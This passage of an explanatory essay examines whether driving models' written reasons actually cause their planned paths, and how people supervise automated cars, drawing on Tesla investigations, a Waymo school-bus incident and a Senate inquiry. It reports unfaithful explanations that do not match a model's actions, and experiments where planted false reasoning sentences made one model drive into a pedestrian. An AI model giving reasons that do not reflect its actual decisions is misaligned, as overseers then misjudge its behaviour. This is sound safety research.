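$$\text{effect of edit} = D(a_{\text{edit}},\, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path the model plans from its own text, $a_{\text{edit}}$ is the path after the edit, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the edit is 0.6 metres.

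For comparison, the researchers blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. The table gives the average effects in metres. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded real drives.

| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Filler text | Decision borrowed | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
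| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. On average, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three changes to the decision had 3.26%. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. These two models seem to need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters much less.

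Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes to the stated decision moved its path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, but deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. A likely explanation is that the sentence usually repeats information that the path generator already gets from the images and the car's motion. Deleting it would then remove little information, while a false sentence would add information that conflicts with the rest. If so, the car's path doesn't normally depend on the stated reason, even though a false one can change it.

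Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled, and the size of the effects supports this. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. The model plans 6.4 seconds ahead. In that time, a car at 25 mph would cover about 70 metres at a steady speed, or about 20 if it braked to a stop at 3 metres per second squared, so switching between "carry on" and "stop" should move the end of the path by about 50 metres. But many of the edits concerned smaller manoeuvres, such as nudging around a truck, for which 2 metres is a large change.

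The percentages are harder to interpret. Blanking every camera is a drastic change that may not have appeared in a model's training, so the response may not show how much the model uses the images on an ordinary drive. The cameras' effect on speed decisions may also be small, since Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 relies far more on its motion history for these decisions. 19% of that effect would then be smaller than it sounds. The distance $D$ also does not measure direction, so a path that moved the wrong way after an edit would count as much as one that followed the new sentence.

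### Removing the object from the picture

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues used scenes in which a model's sentence named one removable object. They collected 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. An image-editing model removed each object, its shadow and its reflections from every frame, and people discarded results that still revealed that the object had been there.

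The models' sentences passed this test in the cases the researchers inspected. None of the new sentences implied that the missing object was still there, which is evidence that the sentences depend on the images.

The planned paths didn't always match the new sentences. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the edited images, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. The test shows that such mismatches happen, but the researchers don't report how often.

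A simpler check, which needs no editing, is to compare the direction a model writes that it will go, left or right, with the side on which its path ends. The two matched for AutoVLA in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). They matched in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. For Alpamayo-1.5, the typical end points of "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart.

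These figures may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are, because the researchers classed each path as left or right by where it ended. A car that moves half a metre left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later, and on a road that bends right it will end up well to the right. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests that many of its statements described turns at junctions, where this problem hardly arises. Comparing each path with the centre of the lane would be fairer.

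AutoVLA's text therefore predicts its turns well, although changing the text's meaning has little effect on the system's path. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. A passenger could reasonably rely on such text to know whether the car is about to turn left, but an engineer could not rely on it to learn why the car turned.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

A faithful explanation has to pick out the visible objects that matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects into three kinds. An object is active if the car would now be moving differently had the object been absent for the last two seconds. It is dormant if it isn't affecting the car now but one realistic change could make it do so within half a second. All other objects are distractors.

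In their example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crosswalk and another car is parked on the right. The light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is dormant because stepping into the road would change what the car has to do. The parked car is a distractor. On the residential street, the half-hidden child is active for a driver who has slowed down because of her and dormant for one who hasn't.

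Chembu and colleagues built 7,285 questions from recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Some are about which objects matter now, and others are about whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. A language model drafted a map of causes for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of these maps. In a later check of 365 questions, fewer than 1% contained errors. The answers are still informed judgements, because nobody can rerun a recorded drive under different conditions.

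The researchers tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. Guessing would have scored 45.8%. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason2 scored highest, at 70.6%, and the best driving model, Impromptu-VLA, scored 69.3%. Four of the 13 models did worse than guessing. One of them was Alpamayo-1.5, which scored 36.9% although it descends from the Cosmos-Reason family. Chembu and colleagues suspect that its training tied its reasoning so closely to ordinary paths that it lost some ability to answer other questions. Some low scores may instead be due to the scoring program, which counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong. This is probably why ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right.

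Driving models tended to do better on active objects than on distractors, while two of the three general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers interpreted the driving models' results as a tendency to treat objects as causally important merely because they stand out. A driving model with this tendency could name a real, noticeable object in its explanation and still give the wrong reason.

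Models that answered questions better also didn't drive noticeably better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question scores and path errors was about −0.1, close to zero. When the researchers told the models about a change, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path, ORION gave nearly the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD, the most responsive model, moved its path meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of cases.

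Finally, the researchers gave four models five contradictory reasons for the same scene, in which a car was accelerating through a green light. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, another warned that the light had turned red, and the others called for fast driving, a left turn and a right turn. With the cameras on, each model produced nearly the same path for all five. OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart once the researchers masked its images, but Alpamayo-1.5's never did, even without images or motion history. The researchers call Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning decorative, but this part of their evidence comes from one scene.

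### The disagreement over Alpamayo-1.5

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's autonomous vehicle laboratory, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model, finding that the text of Alpamayo-1.5 was "strongly causal". The researchers ran the model in a simulator, on an empty city street with a green light, and replaced its sentence at every step, in one case with "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane."

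When the researchers inserted a false sentence about a car that wasn't there, the model slowed down, planning to travel 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance by 0.35 metres, and one telling the model to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. As the false sentence about the car continued from step to step, the shortfall grew, and after 5.9 seconds the model's car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. To check that the procedure itself had no effect, the researchers also reinserted the model's own sentence, and the planned path didn't change.

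They then put obstacles in the simulated road and gave the model the false sentence that the road was clear. The car always stopped when the model used its own text. With the false sentence, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. The false sentence had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The text apparently overrides the image only when the obstacle is a small part of it.

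The model's own text could also make it drive worse. On a quiet suburban route, it described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

Nguyen and colleagues got very different results from ORION. Its text and actions agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. But a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane raised the car's average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. One of ORION's own texts shortened its planned path, and shuffling the words had almost the same effect (0.42 metres against 0.43). Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened the path by 3.7 metres. The text clearly affects ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. Its text and actions probably agree because both depend on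 the same images.

Here are the three tests of Alpamayo-1.5 side by side:

| | Scenes | New text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Recorded real drives | Changed decisions | Distance between paths, compared with blanking the cameras | 14% to 19% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empty simulated street | False obstacles | Change in forward travel, compared with its spread | About one standard deviation; up to 20 m behind after 5.9 s |
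| Chembu and colleagues | One recorded scene at a green light | Five contradictory reasons | Whether the paths spread apart | No visible effect |

The first two results conflict much less than their conclusions do. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect strong partly because of a statistic called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

For the false car, $d$ was about −1. $d$ measures how consistent a change is, not how large. If a false sentence shortened a path by an average of 1 centimetre with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, $d$ would also be −1.

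In metres, the effect at each step was small. Travelling 0.39 metres less in two seconds corresponds to slowing at about 0.2 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely feel. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would shorten the distance by 6 metres over the same period. The effect became large because the same false sentence was repeated at every step for almost six seconds. Manalu and colleagues edited the text once per scene and never had the car follow the new path, so their test couldn't have shown the effect building up.

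Both teams also found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo-1.5, that it affects Alpamayo-R1 less, and that ORION's responses to its text have little to do with meaning. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures for Alpamayo are upper limits. NVIDIA trained the model on real streets, and unfamiliar simulated images probably weaken the influence of its cameras and increase that of the text.

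The third result is harder to reconcile with the other two. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't follow the contradictory reasons even when the model had no images or motion history. When it did have images, the clear view of a green light may have outweighed the text, as the images did with the stopped car, but that can't explain the result without them. The masking or the insertion may have kept the new text from reaching the path generator in a usable form. The other two teams both saw this model's path respond to new text, so this result, which comes from one scene, is weaker evidence than theirs.

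A study from May 2026 found that the path deviated by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it did not. The text may have guided the path, but a change in the scene could also have altered both. ORION's record shows why agreement between text and path isn't enough to establish that the text guides the path.

The evidence suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason has some influence on its driving, usually a small one at any given moment, and more when the cameras provide little information. "Stop for the pedestrian" may contribute to the stop without being its main cause.

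### Training models with and without reasons

Song and colleagues tested whether reasoning text matters by training some models to write reasoning before their path and others to output the path alone. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, far less than leaving out the text about the car's own motion and route did. Reinforcement learning meant to encourage reasoning didn't substantially restore the link between reasoning and planning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the planning mostly bypasses it.

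Manalu and colleagues point out that this method compares models with different training, and a model that never learned to write reasons may have found another way to plan equally well. The result shows that reasoning text isn't necessary for good scores on those drives, but it doesn't show that a model that does write reasons ignores them.

If faithful text doesn't arise by itself, developers could try to train for it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first examined 200 examples from two versions of Alpamayo, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. The reinforcement-learning version often planned better paths even where its text was no better or had become worse. The researchers then built a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links in a VLA model's output, such as whether the description matches the scene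 and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, and used the results as part of the reward in training.

On about 20,000 drives in Germany, the resulting model was consistent on all five links 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a version rewarded for reasoning like the expert examples and 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. The resulting model's path error was about 4% higher than that of the last version.

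The researchers also used an image model to add hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded appropriately in its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. With so few scenes, the reported 1.6-fold improvement means about five successes instead of three. The gap was wider for the paths alone, which responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases for their model and 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. Google's Gemini model supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, painted the hazards and judged the results, so any systematic error it makes could affect all of these figures.

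Consistency is also not enough to show faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could describe the scene correctly, give a sensible reason and plan a matching path, yet compute that path without using the text. ORION comes close to this. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collects 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo-1.5 for testing programs that check, as the car drives, whether the two agree. Such a program could catch a car that writes "yield" and doesn't slow down, but if the car did slow down, the program couldn't determine what had caused it to.

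Making the path depend on the text alone would not be sensible either. "Slow down for the child" doesn't give her position to the nearest 10 centimetres, which the path generator needs. A driving model has to take some information directly from its sensors, so a short sentence will always leave out part of what produces its path. Nguyen and colleagues add that a strong link between the text and the path is itself a danger, because a false sentence can then make the car hit a pedestrian.

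### How well people report their own reasons

People also give plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. In a study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. They said they had chosen based on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

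Language models can also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. When the prompt instead suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

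People can defend choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly switched some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected one had.

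Drivers know little about how they steer. In 2002 Guy Wallis and colleagues asked people to change lanes in a driving simulator while they couldn't see the road. They turned the wheel towards the new lane and then brought it back to the centre, as if that completed the manoeuvre. But the driver also has to turn the wheel past the centre in the opposite direction to straighten the car, or it keeps heading off the road. Experienced drivers make this second turn every time they change lanes, guided by what they see, but apparently don't know they do it.

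More recent work suggests that people can know their own reasons better than earlier studies implied. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the switched-photograph experiment, but an interviewer first helped people to recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people noticed 80% of the switches, compared with 33% without it. In 2025 Adam Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between options with several features and then to say how much each feature had mattered. Their answers matched the weights inferred from their choices reasonably well. People seem to explain their choices more accurately when they can attend to their decision and when the real causes are ones they would think to mention.

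This suggests that a driver's account is more likely to be trustworthy when the cause is obvious than when it is subtle. If a child runs into the road and the driver brakes, she will hardly ever be wrong to say she braked for the child. But she may well be wrong about why she was doing 28 mph rather than 25 beforehand, which could depend on the width of the road or the speed of the car in front. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also mistaken about a subtle influence when they chose between identical items.

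Errors involving reasoning text can also concern something as obvious as a pedestrian. ORION sped up after researchers planted in its reasoning text an instruction to stop for a pedestrian, and Alpamayo-1.5 ran into a visible pedestrian because of a false sentence they had planted. Because the sentences were planted, the comparison with people is inexact. A fairer comparison would be with a driver who hears a passenger shout "all clear". Some people would drive on, but a sober driver who could see someone standing in the middle of the road would almost certainly brake.

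### If neither account is reliable

The human experiments show that people can make up reasons after they act, yet people's accounts are still useful. This weakens the common complaint that a VLA model's reasons are worthless because the model makes them up afterwards. But the experiments don't justify trusting a model's account as much as a person's. The two can be wrong about different things, and listeners have a lifetime of practice in spotting implausible explanations from other people. That practice may mislead them with a VLA model, which can write an equally fluent sentence whether or not the sentence had anything to do with its path.

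AutoVLA's text is good enough for predicting its next turn on drives like those in the tests. But if the text only correlates with the car's path, it gives no assurance about what the car will do in an unfamiliar scene.

In one respect, a machine's stated reason is easier to check than a person's. A developer can rerun a VLA model on the same images with the same random settings, remove the child, and see whether the car still slows down. Nobody can repeat a human driver's decision this way. The stated reason helps by suggesting what to remove. If the stated reason is the child and the car slows just as much without the child, the reason was wrong, and the developer can test another possible cause, such as the car's own falling speed.

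These checks require access to the model and the recording. A passenger who reads "slowing for pedestrian" on a screen has neither.

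## What the difference means for human oversight

A person who supervises a driving system usually knows no more about how it works than a passenger does, but still has to judge when to step in. Suppose the system fails in 10 of every 1,000 situations. Nobody can concentrate fully on all 1,000, so the supervisor is alert only in the 100 that look hard to a person, such as a crowded crossing or a lorry reversing into the road. If eight of the ten failures fall among those 100, the supervisor can catch eight. If the failures are unrelated to what people find hard, the supervisor can expect to catch only one on average, because the 100 situations are a tenth of the total.

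The system is equally reliable in both cases, so its failure rate alone gives no idea of how much a supervisor adds. It would be easy to conclude that a system that fails where people struggle is always easier to supervise. But an alert supervisor may still be too slow or make the wrong move, and this is more likely in situations that people find hard. Say that an alert supervisor rescues 60% of the failures in hard-looking situations and 95% of those in easy-looking ones. The expected number of rescues, out of ten failures, is then:

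| When the supervisor is alert | 8 failures look hard, 2 look easy | 1 failure looks hard, 9 look easy |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the 100 hard-looking situations | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| In all 1,000 situations | 6.7 | 9.2 |

A supervisor who never stopped concentrating would do better with a system that failed differently from a person, just as a second proofreader is most useful when he catches the errors the first tends to miss. This advantage therefore depends largely on whether people can keep concentrating when they rarely have to intervene.

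### The person in the seat

People tend to get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch, which is discouraging for human oversight. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Watching a road is less dull, but Eric Greenlee and colleagues (2018) found a similar decline in a driving simulator. During a 40-minute automated drive, people detected fewer hazards as time went on and reacted to them more slowly.

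Drivers also need time to take over. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control from automation and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average, with study averages ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In 2.7 seconds a car at 25 mph travels 30 metres, which is the whole distance to the half-hidden child. In many of these experiments an alarm prompted the driver to take over, but a driver assistance system gives no alarm for a hazard it has missed.

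People supervising a self-driving car can fail to prevent a crash even when they are looking at the hazard. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. It drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. The participants had been told about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. A later analysis found that people who trusted the car to avoid the object reacted later, and that requiring participants to hold the wheel had no clear effect.

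People may be less careful on a test track, where they can assume nobody will let them get hurt. But the result fits the passenger's mistaken inference from a week of uneventful rides. After the car had driven correctly for half an hour, these people could see the obstacle and apparently assumed the car would respond to it as they would.

### How owners think their cars think

Owners who use driver assistance every day develop their own theories about when to trust it. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners, 12 of whom drove Teslas. All had owned their cars for at least six months. The owners often described the car as they would a person, saying it could "see", "hesitate" or get confused.

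One owner thought the car stopped on busy streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had driven across Montana and North Dakota, thought the car couldn't keep going without regular input from other traffic. A third had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. A fourth said his car avoided only things that looked like cones.

The theory about cones is close to how a detector with a fixed set of categories works, and it gives people a good reason to watch for debris. The theory about busy streets is riskier. Someone who holds it may correctly predict that the car will hesitate in a crowd, but they would attribute this to a human limit on attention and so expect the car to drive best on an empty road. A stationary object on an otherwise empty road is the kind of scene in which the research model Alpamayo-1.5 planned to drive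 into what it had detected.

These theories affected how people drove. The owner who described a tourist town's boardwalks, with people crossing everywhere, turned the system off there. Another said that on a familiar highway you could "sing and dance and eat dinner" as long as you held the wheel and looked down the road. He found other drives exhausting because he was constantly ready to grab the wheel.

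None of the owners could properly check their theories. They found sudden braking for no visible reason especially hard to explain, and their guesses included shadows under bridges and an optical illusion of a hole. Only one person described regularly using the car's button to send recordings to the engineers, and he didn't know what happened to the recordings. None of them knew whether other owners had the same problems in the same places. The study included only 16 people, 13 of them men, so it can't show how common each theory is, and Perry and Ammari didn't test the theories against the cars' behaviour. It does show that months of experience can leave a supervisor with only a patchy account of where the system fails.

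### Tesla's drivers and the investigators

The most detailed evidence from real roads comes from investigations of Tesla's Autopilot, an older driver assistance system than Full Self-Driving, which began after crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside. In the crashes with available video, NHTSA found that drivers would have been able to see the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, while drivers need an average of 2.7 seconds to take over.

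NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, it set aside more than half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten seconds in 19.

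These figures don't measure how often supervision fails, because they cover only crashes and leave out drivers who steered away in time. But many of the drivers who crashed had plenty of time to react. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that was easy to switch on and steered firmly enough to encourage drivers to trust it.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen those checks. The following year NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, citing at least 20 crashes in updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024)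 that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

Full Self-Driving is harder to supervise in one respect, because it also handles city streets, where drivers have less time to react. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with the system. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light. A separate investigation concerns whether the system warns drivers when glare or dust impairs its view.

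On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) stresses that investigators had not confirmed the system was active. If it was, the driver monitoring failed as well as the driving, because a monitor should at least prevent the car from relying on a sleeping driver to supervise it.

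Courts have also had to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible. He had Autopilot on and was reaching for his phone, and he testified that he believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash because the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The company said it would appeal.

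In December 2025 California's DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of its driver assistance was misleading. Neither decision establishes how often drivers misunderstand the system, but the driver in Florida had made the same inference that the track experiment tested, that if the car sees something, it will brake for it.

### One wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case one car fails, because the cars ask for help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, the driverless-truck company's letter to Senator Markey, Interiano (2026) compares Aurora's remote staff to dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its agents don't watch over particular cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for the next one.

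Remote assistance solves the problem of keeping a person vigilant, but it creates another. A person in the driver's seat is alert when a situation looks hard to them, while a remote assistant is told only about situations that the automated driving system classifies as hard or ambiguous. If the system mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may not request help.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of the road and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove on. The morning was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to the NTSB. The car behind followed the Waymo past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

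The agent's answer was wrong, and a trained person with a clear view should have got it right. But the NTSB has not yet reported what the agent could see. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image or a brief clip might have misled the agent. Unfamiliarity with American roads seems an unlikely explanation, because this agent was in Michigan. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, since half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines with local licences.

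The question was also badly designed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. Asking whether a stop arm was out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would have separated these and let the agent express uncertainty without sending the car past the bus.

Even a clear "No" shouldn't always have been enough. Suppose the car's own sensors gave a probability $p$ that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

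$$\frac{0.02\,p}{0.02\,p + 0.98\,(1-p)}$$

If the chance that children were boarding was 50% before the answer, the answer lowers it to 2%. If it was 90%, the answer lowers it to 16%, and if it was 99%, to 67%. Waiting another minute does very little harm by comparison. A second opinion from another agent would help, but repeating this calculation would greatly overstate how much if both agents saw the same poor image and the same ambiguous question.

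Waymo says the ADS rejects suggested paths that are unsafe. A suggested path is fairly easy to check, because the sensors can detect whether something is in the way. An answer about flashing lights is harder to check, since the car requested help because its own reading was inconclusive. Still, Waymo also says in its letter that the ADS keeps validating suggestions as it drives, and this car must have had a closer view of the stop arms as it approached them.

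Most likely, the agent was mistaken, the question was ambiguous, and the car gave the answer too much weight. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. It could still find a fault in the connection or the display that changes how much blame the agent deserves.

### The San Francisco power cut

The Austin car was waiting for one answer, but during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, many Waymo cars were waiting at once and blocking traffic. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute the blockages to cars confused by the lack of traffic lights. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for help and said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

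Such a surge can build up quickly. Suppose 40 agents are free and each answer takes 20 seconds, so they can handle 120 requests a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for two and a half minutes. Each stopped car may also block others that had not requested help.

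According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of robotaxis stalled in junctions and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout, and the mayor asked for their removal. Waymo later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but fewer people will check whether the car has interpreted the junction correctly.

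When remote help fails, people on the street have to deal with the car, even though nobody asked them to supervise it. School Bus Fleet reports that an Austin police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo, and that first responders had stepped in at least six similar times.

### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry of early 2026 was the first detailed look at remote assistance across the industry. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The incident does disprove any claim that the cars always reject harmful advice, though one case can't show how often they fail to.

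Much of the office's report concerns delay on the connection. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. May Mobility's delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds on average but 500 at worst, and Zoox's worst was 333. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 25 mph, a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so a person steering it with that delay would be reacting to where it was 5.6 metres earlier. Delay matters far less for a stopped car waiting for advice, because the agent takes seconds to read the question and think. In Austin, the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture half a second old should have shown them.

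How often agents give wrong answers matters more, but there are no public figures on this. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents' correctness and handling time, withdraws their certification at once after a mistake and retrains everyone every six months. It also had an outside company audit the programme's training and working practices in 2025, which is useful but doesn't provide an error rate. Measuring handling time could encourage quick answers, depending on how supervisors use the figure.

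Waymo has a reasonable argument against publishing the raw number of requests. It says its cars resolve the great majority of them before an agent replies, so a high count could simply mean that the cars are cautious. That argument doesn't apply to the share of replies that changed what a car did, or the share that were wrong. Waymo also treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, although anyone can estimate it from figures in the same letter.

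Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote operators. No federal standard covers the operators' qualifications, their workload or the questions that cars may send them.

### The regulator

Regulators can study a failure for months, far longer than the seconds a driver had to catch it, but they depend heavily on what companies file. Recall reports have revealed a lot, including what caused Waymo's school-bus violations and the conditions that led its cars onto flooded roads, but they provide much less evidence about whether a repair works.

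In Tesla's Autopilot recall, for example, the company had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). If the defect were a loose bolt, that figure would come close to measuring the repair. But the defect was that drivers stopped paying attention, and the figure doesn't show how many of them now do.

Companies must report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so an incident report doesn't establish that the system was still in control at impact, let alone that it caused the crash. The written description could help settle this, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more deadly crashes in the filings and question how much the public can learn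 from redacted records. Waymo and Zoox say they don't request confidentiality for their descriptions.

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in a crash report. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that much of the evidence from Austin exists because its school buses carry cameras that record passing traffic. In Atlanta, the reports depended on people who happened to see a violation. A city without cameras could have just as many violations but far fewer on record.

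A petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones shows how little information a regulator may start with. When NHTSA (2026) opened a file on it in October, the supporting evidence was three videos from social media, and the agency had to estimate the fleet's size, which it put at 1,000 cars. The allegation may be true, and it would be simple to check with the cars' own speed records, but outsiders have no way to do so.

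NTSB investigations usually go deeper than recall reports, but the NTSB's recommendations aren't binding. Koopman notes that NHTSA itself has often failed to respond to them satisfactorily. He still expects the Austin investigation to be valuable, because other companies can learn from findings that Waymo would otherwise keep to itself.

### Watching the driver

Driver monitoring has the strongest practical case of any remedy. A camera can detect closed eyes or a phone, and the car can then warn the driver, slow down or lock the driver out. If the driver's account of the Fairfield crash is true, monitoring would be the obvious protection against a similar one.

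A system that checks only for hands on the wheel is much weaker. One owner whom Perry and Ammari interviewed satisfied the sensor by resting his elbow on the armrest to keep a steady pull on the wheel. Drivers also learn how a warning system works. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. Warnings that escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64% over the month. The drivers had learned to respond in time but also spent more time on other things.

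The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study were looking at the object they hit, so a better gaze-tracking camera won't solve the problem. Gaze can show that a person has a chance to notice a hazard, but not whether they realise that the car will do nothing about it.

### Keeping the car out of trouble

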